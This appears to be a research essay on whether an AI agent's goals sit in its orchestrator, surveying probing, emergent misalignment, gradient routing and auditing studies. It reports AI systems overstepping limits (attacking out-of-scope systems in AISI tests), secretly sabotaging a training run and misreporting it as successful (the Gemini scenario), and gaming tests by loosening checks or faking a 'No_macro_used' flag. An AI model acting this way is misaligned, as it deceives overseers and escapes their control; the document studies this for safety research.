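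The first experiment used puzzles with several candidate answers, and took activations from just before the model named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was correct only 22.1% of the time, hardly better than the 18.6% for guessing. Sixteen tokens before the model stated its final answer, this probe still did no better than chance, but one token before, it was correct 85.7% of the time.

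This objection applies most to probes at the end of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent measured their 0.976 just before the model outputs its decision, so we can't tell from it how much earlier the decision formed. The objection applies less to Esakkiraja and colleagues' first probe, because a passage of reasoning separates it from the tool call.

Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a probe could read its final answer much more easily than the option it would name next. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer was 40 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was not just detecting which option was right.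 The model, task and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, and the researchers could not determine which of these differences caused the reversal.

The researchers also tried to change the puzzle answers directly. When they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's, the model named the second candidate in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This was an exploratory test, and their steering attempt failed its own check. It still illustrates how, in practice, someone could edit what a worker is about to write without changing what it eventually does.

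These studies do not support a single rule about when workers decide. A worker may settle a routine tool call before it writes anything, but work out a harder choice as it reasons. Its orchestrator could not easily tell which had happened, because the written reasoning can look equally thorough either way.

### A map, a plan and a useless key

A worker has many choices to make in a task that takes many moves. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. A probe on the model's activations before it reasoned could correctly identify about 75% of the squares as a wall, an open square, the goal or the model's own position. The decoded map was imprecise. On the largest grids, which were 15 by 15, the probe's best estimates of the goal's and the model's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

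A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions. The table shows how reasoning changed what the probes could decode.

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

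Random guessing would get five moves in a row right about 0.1% of the time, since 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001. The activations therefore contained some information about a longer route, but not a reliable plan. Reasoning made the next move easier to read from the activations, but made the map and later moves harder to read. Someone monitoring a worker might learn more about where it is heading before it reasons, and more about its next action afterwards.

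The maps also help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been correct if the decoded map had been the real one, so many of its errors look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map. This explanation is tentative, because Arghal and colleagues could rarely change the model's moves by changing its activations. They succeeded only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the move. The probes could also decode the map elsewhere, but changing a single layer there had no effect.

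Some moves were not mistakes of this kind. In one version of the task, the model had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal, and it succeeded every time. With the door removed, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of those went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly half presumably expected from a model with no preference.

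Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. The resulting pull toward the key is a weak candidate for a goal of the model's own. It persisted when the key had no use, but the model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door, and nobody tested whether the pull would persist under a completely different goal.

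A weak preference of this kind can still settle a choice when the instructions allow more than one option. If two repairs to the shop's receipts would both satisfy the engineer, any habit the patch writer has learned may decide which one the shop gets. Often this will not matter, but it would if one repair made the code harder to maintain, because the reason for the choice would not appear in the engineer's request or the orchestrator's plan.

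### Cheating on delegated tasks

Workers also make choices that their instructions rule out. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating cheated. The models had to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden sequence of characters, and the rules limited what they could attack. Some searched the internet for the solution or attacked systems outside the task, including the one they were running on. Another language model reviewed the records of each run for such attempts and probably missed some.

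AISI had accidentally made one of the tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran a program on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

This persistence looks like the pursuit of a goal, and the variety of methods makes a single fixed habit unlikely. But AISI had given the model the goal of finding the hidden sequence, and the model disregarded the limits on how to reach it. A worker can therefore cheat without any goal of its own if it gives too much weight to the result it was asked for and too little to the conditions attached. Someone reading the orchestrator's instructions would learn the goal and the conditions, but not how the worker weighs them.

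In other cases, the models may have misunderstood the rules. When AISI asked them about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, which AISI says may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Misunderstanding can't explain every case, since some models considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

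Cheating varied between the models, but AISI found no clear trend as models became more capable, and concluded that the details of training have a substantial influence. This fits a learned tendency better than a lack of skill, but the tendency could be a habit of taking shortcuts or an aim of having a success recorded. The swap test would show whether the cheating depends on the worker or the instruction, and removing the usual shortcut would help to tell a habit from an aim.

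There is stronger evidence of a worker acting against its instructions, though it comes from invented scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary mistakes from cases where a model understands that it is in conflict with its operator and pursues its own aim anyway. They examine what the model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how small changes to the scenario affected its behaviour.

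In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping a team remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The message history showed that Gemini had objected and that the project's leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini put a file of zeros where the training program would load the team's approved values. The program ran normally but removed nothing. Gemini reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions. An orchestrator that received the first report would have had no reason to doubt it.

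Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run, though all of them overrode the team openly in some runs. The objection came partly from the message history, so it was not entirely an aim that Gemini brought to the task. But every model had the same scenario, so the secrecy seems to depend on the model. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce this behaviour and had refined this one partly on Gemini. In 12 of the runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. The figures are therefore poor estimates of how often this would happen in ordinary work.

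### Choices that the orchestrator never sees

The third premise is false for workers of this kind, but many of their choices are harmless. The table lists some choices the patch writer might make while repairing the shop's receipts.

| Choice | What the orchestrator receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Which search command to use | The same file | None |
| Whether to look up the tax rule or rely on memory | A patch | Wrong receipts if the rule has changed |
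| What to assume where the instructions are silent | A patch based on the assumption | Depends on whether the engineer would agree |
| Whether to repair the code or loosen the test | A patch and a pass | The shop may lose its check |
| What to leave out of the final report | A report with no visible gap | The other choices are harder to discover |

A worker's choice matters most when it changes the result in a way the orchestrator wouldn't notice, especially if the worker tends to choose the same way on every task. Unlike a careless assumption that affects one patch, a consistent preference for loosening tests could gradually remove most of the shop's checks. The orchestrator might never see the pattern if it received each report separately and each looked like a success.

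The runtime can expose some of these choices, because every tool call passes through it. Engineers could have it record each edit to a test file and send that record to the orchestrator with the worker's report. Asking the worker is less reliable, since the models that AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

However, a record of tool calls doesn't show the calls that the worker decided not to make. If the patch writer relies on its memory of the tax rule, the record shows no lookup, and the orchestrator would notice only if it knew that one was necessary. Engineers can take some of these choices away from the worker, for example by having the runtime look up the current tax rule before every repair and run the tests from a locked copy, but only if they have thought of those choices in advance.

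## When one network supplies both the skill and the decisions

The orchestrator and the workers in an agent are often copies of one language model with different prompts, as in the Fermat experiment. They have different roles but the same weights, so whatever training has left in the weights, including any goal or bad habit, is present in the orchestrator and in every worker.

### What copies share and what a prompt changes

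Copies of a model differ only in their prompts, their accumulated histories, and the tools the runtime gives them. A prompt can assign a goal, supply facts or written know-how, and rule out certain actions. But it works only while it is in the input, and a tendency it suppresses can return when someone deletes the relevant instruction.

Early versions of Anthropic's research agents consistently chose web pages designed to rank highly in searches over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Human testers noticed this, and adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. Engineers can use this remedy only for tendencies they know about, and it works only if the model follows the advice, which isn't guaranteed, since the models that AISI caught cheating had also received rules.

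Dividing the roles can still improve the work. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. The company attributes such gains mainly to the amount of text a team can process. On a web-browsing benchmark, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A team can therefore beat a single agent even if all its members have the same skills and aims.

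Separate prompts also help with checking. Slides from UT Austin advise programmers to have a model review a change in a fresh context, with the change but not the builder's explanation. The reviewer then has no earlier choice to defend. In the payments example, a fresh copy of the patch writer's model might object to a loosened comparison that the patch writer had justified in its reasoning. But if training had taught the model to accept loosened comparisons, the reviewer would probably accept this one too.

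Further training of the shared model affects every role it plays. If developers trained it to write patches, the orchestrator would change too, even if its prompt stayed the same. How much it changed would depend on how far the effects of narrow training spread.

### A narrow skill that changed unrelated answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow task can also change how it responds to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. In some answers it expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training examples. The researchers called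 this emergent misalignment.

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by having a second language model rate each answer for alignment and coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the standard thresholds: an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues originally found a rate of 20% on eight questions they selected because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better estimate of how common the effect was.

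The controls matter more than the exact rate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on neither secure code nor insecure code requested for teaching produced the effect. So learning to write insecure code was not enough to change the model's other answers. They changed when the assistant in the training examples harmed users by giving them flawed code they had not asked for.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can do some damage. One prompt was the start of a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

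GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. The misalignment also appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment, so developers could often have avoided the misalignment and kept most of the skill by stopping training early.

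These results count against the second premise, that training a component for skill gives it no goals of its own. Unlike the mesa-optimization argument, they don't depend on the model learning to search. But giving a hostile answer to a question doesn't amount to pursuing a goal, and a model that gives such answers 6% of the time may have no stable goal.

An Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) comes closer to showing one. According to the summary in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a model that had learned to cheat for reward in training later attempted sabotage when it worked as a programming agent, including in the study's own code. Safety training with chat-like prompts restored good behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. An engineer on the payments software could therefore get reassuring answers from the orchestrator and still learn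 little about how the same weights would behave as the patch writer.

The same study found a remedy that resembles the teaching control. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not become misaligned in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a case in which cheating did not lead to such severe misconduct.

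### Why the change spreads

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic essay, explains emergent misalignment by what the training examples imply about a character. A language model learns from its basic training to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it answers a user. If the Assistant slips flaws into someone's code in the training examples, it resembles a malicious character more than a careful one, and malicious characters also say hostile things about humanity.

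The reasoning resembles updating a probability on evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives a 1% chance to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer inserts an unrequested flaw half the time, and a careful one does so by accident 0.5% of the time. After one such flaw, the probability of malice is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 50%

If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both kinds of programmer would supply it, and the probability would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is literally this kind of updating, but the comparison explains why the same code can have such different effects.

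*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports internal evidence for this account in GPT-4o. Artificially activating one of the model's features steers the model toward misalignment. In the original training text, the same feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from text about such characters.

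Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They propose that misconduct spreads to prompts that the model represents much as it represents its training examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance in the model's activations between each of 822 prompts and the average training example. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Changing the format from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same, roughly halved the rate of misalignment.

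They also compared the fine-tuned models with models prompted to act evil. If fine-tuning produces a generally evil character, the two should behave alike. But on average, distance correlated strongly with harmfulness in the fine-tuned models (−0.75 in this test) and hardly at all in the prompted ones (−0.08). This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the correlations in the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one of the four models the evil prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. A character could also behave worse in familiar situations than in strange ones, so the two explanations may both be partly right.

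The distance account implies that if the patch writer and the orchestrator share weights, training the patch writer on bad patches would affect the orchestrator most when the orchestrator's prompts looked like patch-writing tasks. An orchestrator that plans software repairs would be affected more than one that plans holidays.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is stable enough to need a single explanation. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but the result turned out to depend largely on the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct can differ substantially in the kinds they show. A developer who knew only that rate could not tell whether a shared model was more likely to deceive its user or to give dangerous advice.

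### Directions for character traits

If narrow training changes a model's character, developers may be able to detect the change in its activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors for this purpose. A persona vector is a steering direction computed from a model's activations with and without a trait, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers can use the vector to strengthen or weaken the trait, or measure how far a model's activations lie along it to watch for changes during training or use. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. Prompts and training data both moved a model along these vectors, so both may act on the same internal representation of character. Lu and colleagues found another direction that separates the helpful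 Assistant from other characters, and emotional conversations could push a model away from the Assistant's end. Two copies of one model could therefore differ in character after long and different histories.

The vectors do not transfer reliably between models with different training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on bad medical advice, which made 4.5% of its answers misaligned. Removing the misalignment vector extracted from this model reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing one extracted from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even where vectors agree, it remains open whether the same parts of the network cause the misconduct.

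### The character and the network behind it

The persona account raises the question of whether an AI system's goals belong to the Assistant or to the network that produces the Assistant's words. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

- **Operating system:** the network only simulates, and all goals belong to the characters, much as the laws of physics have no plans for the people they govern.
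- **Router:** the network has also learned a simple rule for choosing which character to simulate, and the rule can serve an aim that no character has.
- **Shoggoth:** the network has goals of its own, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The name comes from a fictional monster that people draw wearing a friendly mask.

Another possibility is an actor, a second humanlike character who plays the Assistant and may distort the part for personal ends.

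Their example of a router has two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its user although neither character does, so someone who examined only the characters would find no dishonesty.

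Two arguments support the view that goals belong mainly to the characters a network simulates. First, basic training gives the network ways to simulate people with all sorts of goals, so later training can reach a good score by adapting these instead of building a new source of goals. Second, when a prompt isn't formatted as a conversation, trained models mostly continue it as a pure text predictor would. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest.

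However, some behaviour crosses that boundary. In one test, the user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water supply, and broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing the rest of the user's message rather than the Assistant's reply, chose the outcome that led to the harmless problem 88% of the time and the one that led to the poisoning program 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability across 50 versions of the test. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles the matter, and they expect that a much larger amount of reinforcement learning could create goals outside any character, as it can in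 networks that learn chess from scratch.

Where a shared model's goals lie affects how much prompts can give its roles different goals. If goals belong to the characters the model plays, different prompts might give the orchestrator and the patch writer partly different goals, though both would start from the same Assistant. If the network itself has goals, both roles have them whatever character each prompt calls up, and rewriting the orchestrator's prompt would not remove them.

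### Training that confines a behaviour

Developers could also try to separate the skill from the decisions within the network's weights. The skill and the wider misconduct seem partly separable there. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed a small set of weights before fine-tuning, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour but became less misaligned elsewhere. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by limiting how much training strengthened certain features, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

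Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding in advance where a network will learn something. Ordinary training may adjust every weight in response to every example. Gradient routing multiplies the adjustment by a mask. In a simple version, each weight θᵢ changes by

Δθᵢ = −η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂θᵢ

where L is the error on example x, η is the step size, and the mask mᵢ(x) is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. Developers can send all examples of one kind to one region of the network and later delete that region.

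To be of much use, the method must also work on examples that people haven't labelled. Cloud and colleagues found evidence that it can. When they confined learning about the word "California" to a single number in the activations, that number also came to represent "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once a region contains something useful for related examples, learning it elsewhere improves the network's performance less.

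Later work has mostly confined knowledge to particular parts of a network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on Wikipedia and then removed the part that held biology. Retraining it to its former level took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after an older method of erasing knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into separate modules that developers can switch off. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar mask to models that already consist of many small expert networks. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), however, masking made a model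 worse in general even before the researchers removed anything.

Confining behaviour to one part of a network comes closer to supporting the localization claim. The 2024 study did this in a tiny grid world, where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost and the researchers could only sometimes see which it reached. They routed the episodes they could see into two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, then used only the diamond module. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties avoided ghosts when the researchers could see the result but went to nearby ghosts when they could not. The routed agent did better, even with only 1% of squares under observation.

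*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to cheating that closely resembles the payments example. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by returning both a solution and the function that tested it. It could cheat by returning a test that always passed, by removing a check from the test, or by changing the puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the first method. The researchers added two sets of new neurons to the model, one of them removable. Runs that the monitor flagged changed only the removable set, and other runs changed both. The model also practised separate programming tasks with the removable set switched off.

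| Training method | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26%, by removing a check |
| Two sets of neurons without routing, one removed | About 22% |
| Routing, before removal | Up to 38%, with tests that always pass |
| Routing, after removal | Nearly 0% |

The penalty taught the model to cheat in the way the monitor missed. Routing did not encourage this, since the monitor never affected the reward. After deletion, the model's solve rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. But the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during routed training, so this experiment did not test whether deletion would remove them. Experiments on a much smaller model did test this, and deletion suppressed undetected cheating too.

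Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded runs of programming agents. Half of the runs contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. After removal, the model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when a prompt told it to, whereas the untrained model cheated on roughly 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods led to so little cheating that routing had no clear advantage. The researchers also trained only one model with each method.

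Gradient routing has therefore confined behaviour as well as knowledge, but so far only behaviour that developers could recognise at least some of the time. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports a related attempt to separate cheating without labels, which suppressed about 63% of it. The method also does not separate decisions from skills, since the neurons that remain after deletion still supply the skill of solving the puzzle and determine how the network solves it.

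### Three ways to build the payments system

The shop could use one model in every role, separately trained models, or a trained orchestrator that directs only plain code. The table compares these options, assuming training has left some model with a tendency to loosen tests.

| | One model in all roles | Separately trained models | Orchestrator over plain code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tendency could be | In every role | In the patch writer alone, or in several models | In the orchestrator |
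| Further training on patches | Changes every role | Changes the patch writer | Changes the orchestrator |
| Review of a patch | A fresh copy may share the tendency | A different model may object | Code can reject any edit to the test file |
| Main cost | Shared faults | Training and running several models | Code can make only the repairs it was written for |

When one model fills every role, rewriting the orchestrator's instructions might not remove the tendency from either role. The engineer can still run the swap test by giving the patch writer a different model and leaving the orchestrator alone. If the tampering stops, the patch writer's weights were responsible. But the orchestrator still runs on those weights and might make similar choices in its own work, such as calling a doubtful repair complete.

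Training the patch writer and the orchestrator separately prevents changes to the patch writer from affecting the orchestrator. Roland and colleagues treat separately trained models as the gold standard for giving different users different capabilities, but consider them too expensive for the largest models. Developers often start from one general model and fine-tune it for each role, as Erdogan and colleagues did with their planner and executor. The two models then share whatever the general model had learned. A reviewer from another developer would probably be more independent, though similar training data and rewards could still produce similar faults.

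Plain code removes the patch writer's discretion. A program can replace one rounding rule with another and run the tests from a locked copy, and it has no tendencies from training. But the orchestrator must now decide which line is wrong and what should replace it. It then makes every choice that the programmers did not make in advance, as the localization claim requires. The arrangement meets this requirement by giving one network both the decisions and the skill of repairing software, so training the orchestrator to repair software better could also change what it pursues.

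## Whether the deciding component can be read and changed

Having all of a system's goals in its orchestrator would help people control the system only if they could read and change those goals, which is the fourth premise of the localization claim. When the orchestrator runs on a language model, people could look for its goals in its written instructions, the reasoning it writes before it acts, or its activations.

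### What instructions and written reasoning leave out

Instructions are the easiest of these to read and rewrite, but they contain only the given goal and leave gaps for the model to fill. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models from four developers more than 300,000 questions about trade-offs between values. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in written specifications of how models should behave, and each model had its own pattern of priorities. An orchestrator told to correct the receipts, keep the charges unchanged and finish by noon has to set its own priorities if it can't do all three.

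Other text in the prompt can affect a model's answer as much as the request does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. When the prompt also contained a line of code that gave a small reward for even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The effect depends on the exact prompt, but an orchestrator's prompt is full of similar material, such as test scripts and scoring rules.

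Written reasoning can reveal more, although a model may have made its choice before it starts to write. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro (a named shortcut for a longer piece of code). It used one anyway and set the variable `No_macro_used` to "True". When a tool translated the model's activations into text, that text described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, but the model never mentioned this in its own writing.

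The same tool can detect signs that a model suspects it is in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular programming benchmark and below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its behaviour and written reasoning during the test are weak evidence of what it will pursue in real use.

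Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Translating activations into text

The translation tool, called a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns a vector of activations h into a description in ordinary language. The other sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ, its best reconstruction of h. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ close to h, and researchers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

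FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average vector, and E is the average over many activations. The score is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true. The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Claims are more accurate when they concern general themes or recur over several tokens. An engineer can check a claim about the text against the text, but has no such check for a claim about what the orchestrator is trying to do. The tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so it would be impractical to run on every token of a long task.

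Researchers can also use the tool to change a model by editing a description, converting the original and edited versions into vectors, and steering the model with the difference. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Opus 4.6's plan for the carrot couplet, the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced strange lines. In the number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model much more likely to give the odd number the user had requested. But this edit changed only what the model represented as rewarded. It did not change the model's readiness to put a reward ahead of the user's request, which engineers would need to change in an orchestrator.

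A description may also mention something that had no effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (jaisood) found that two publicly released autoencoders could name an influence on a model, but their descriptions did not show whether it had changed the outcome. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general warning, drawing on a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An engineer who finds a goal in an orchestrator's activations should therefore check whether the tool also finds that goal in models that don't have it.

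### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors find a hidden goal by planting one. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To succeed, an auditor must find the motive that connects the odd behaviours.

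Earlier successes at this task depended on the training data. Auditors could search it for suspicious documents or use a tool trained on those documents. An automated auditor failed when it had a similar tool trained on other text. A company that uses another company's model normally can't search that model's training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditing agent could find the model's motive without the data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's description of the model's activations referred to this as a known bias of reward models. When autoencoders were trained on a later layer, their descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them.

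Even this modest success may not carry over to a goal that nobody planted. The test model was trained on a detailed account of reward-model biases, so it already had a concept of its own motive. An orchestrator that learned from rewards to prefer work that merely looks finished would not have been trained on a description of that preference. The auditors also knew that there was something to find in the test model.

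### Success rates across many models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 versions of one language model, and trained each version not to confess to it. The standing instructions gave each model a fictitious name and maker but did not mention its behaviour. An auditing agent could question the models and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. The table shows some of the results.

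| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many answers with openings chosen by another model | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools relied on the model's text rather than its activations, and each used another model to write many varied prompts. Allowing ten guesses also makes these rates look more useful than they are, because an engineer with one correct guess among the ten would still have to find out which one it was.

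Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the plain-text tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents that described their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Goals learned from rewards are probably closer to behaviour learned from examples, since the model doesn't learn them by reading a description.

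Another approach is to train models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that made each copy report its own behaviour. The auditing agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts with the adapter and 53% with the next-best method they tested. The adapter's result is barely above the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for plain-text continuations. On a replica of the model with the planted objective, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the aim of scoring well with reward models.

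The adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. It also works less well for behaviours that were already in the original model. Two behaviours appeared in 22% and 26% of reports when the researchers added them later, but in only 8% and 10% when they were present from the start. An orchestrator's goal would therefore be harder to detect if it came from the general model that developers started with. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a critique of *Introspection Adapters*, found that inserting a few words at the start of the answer could make the adapter misreport almost every time.

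Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The models then admitted to hidden objectives when questioned, too. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for models without this training, where a score of 1 would mean no missed objectives and no false alarms. The share of details recovered varied from 28% to 100%. The method is promising for planted objectives, but an objective that a model cannot describe would be a harder test.

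Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

### Replacing the goal of a search

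With much better tools, developers might be able to replace a goal directly. Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his proposal "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the general search procedure inside a network, find the network's concept for the goal that people want, and make the search aim at that concept. This would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the objective themselves. For it to work, several things must be true:

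1. The network contains a general search, and its goal is separate from the rest of the procedure.
2. The network can represent the goal that people want.
3. Researchers can find the search and the concept, and connect them.
4. The search still works well with a different goal.
5. People have chosen a suitable goal.

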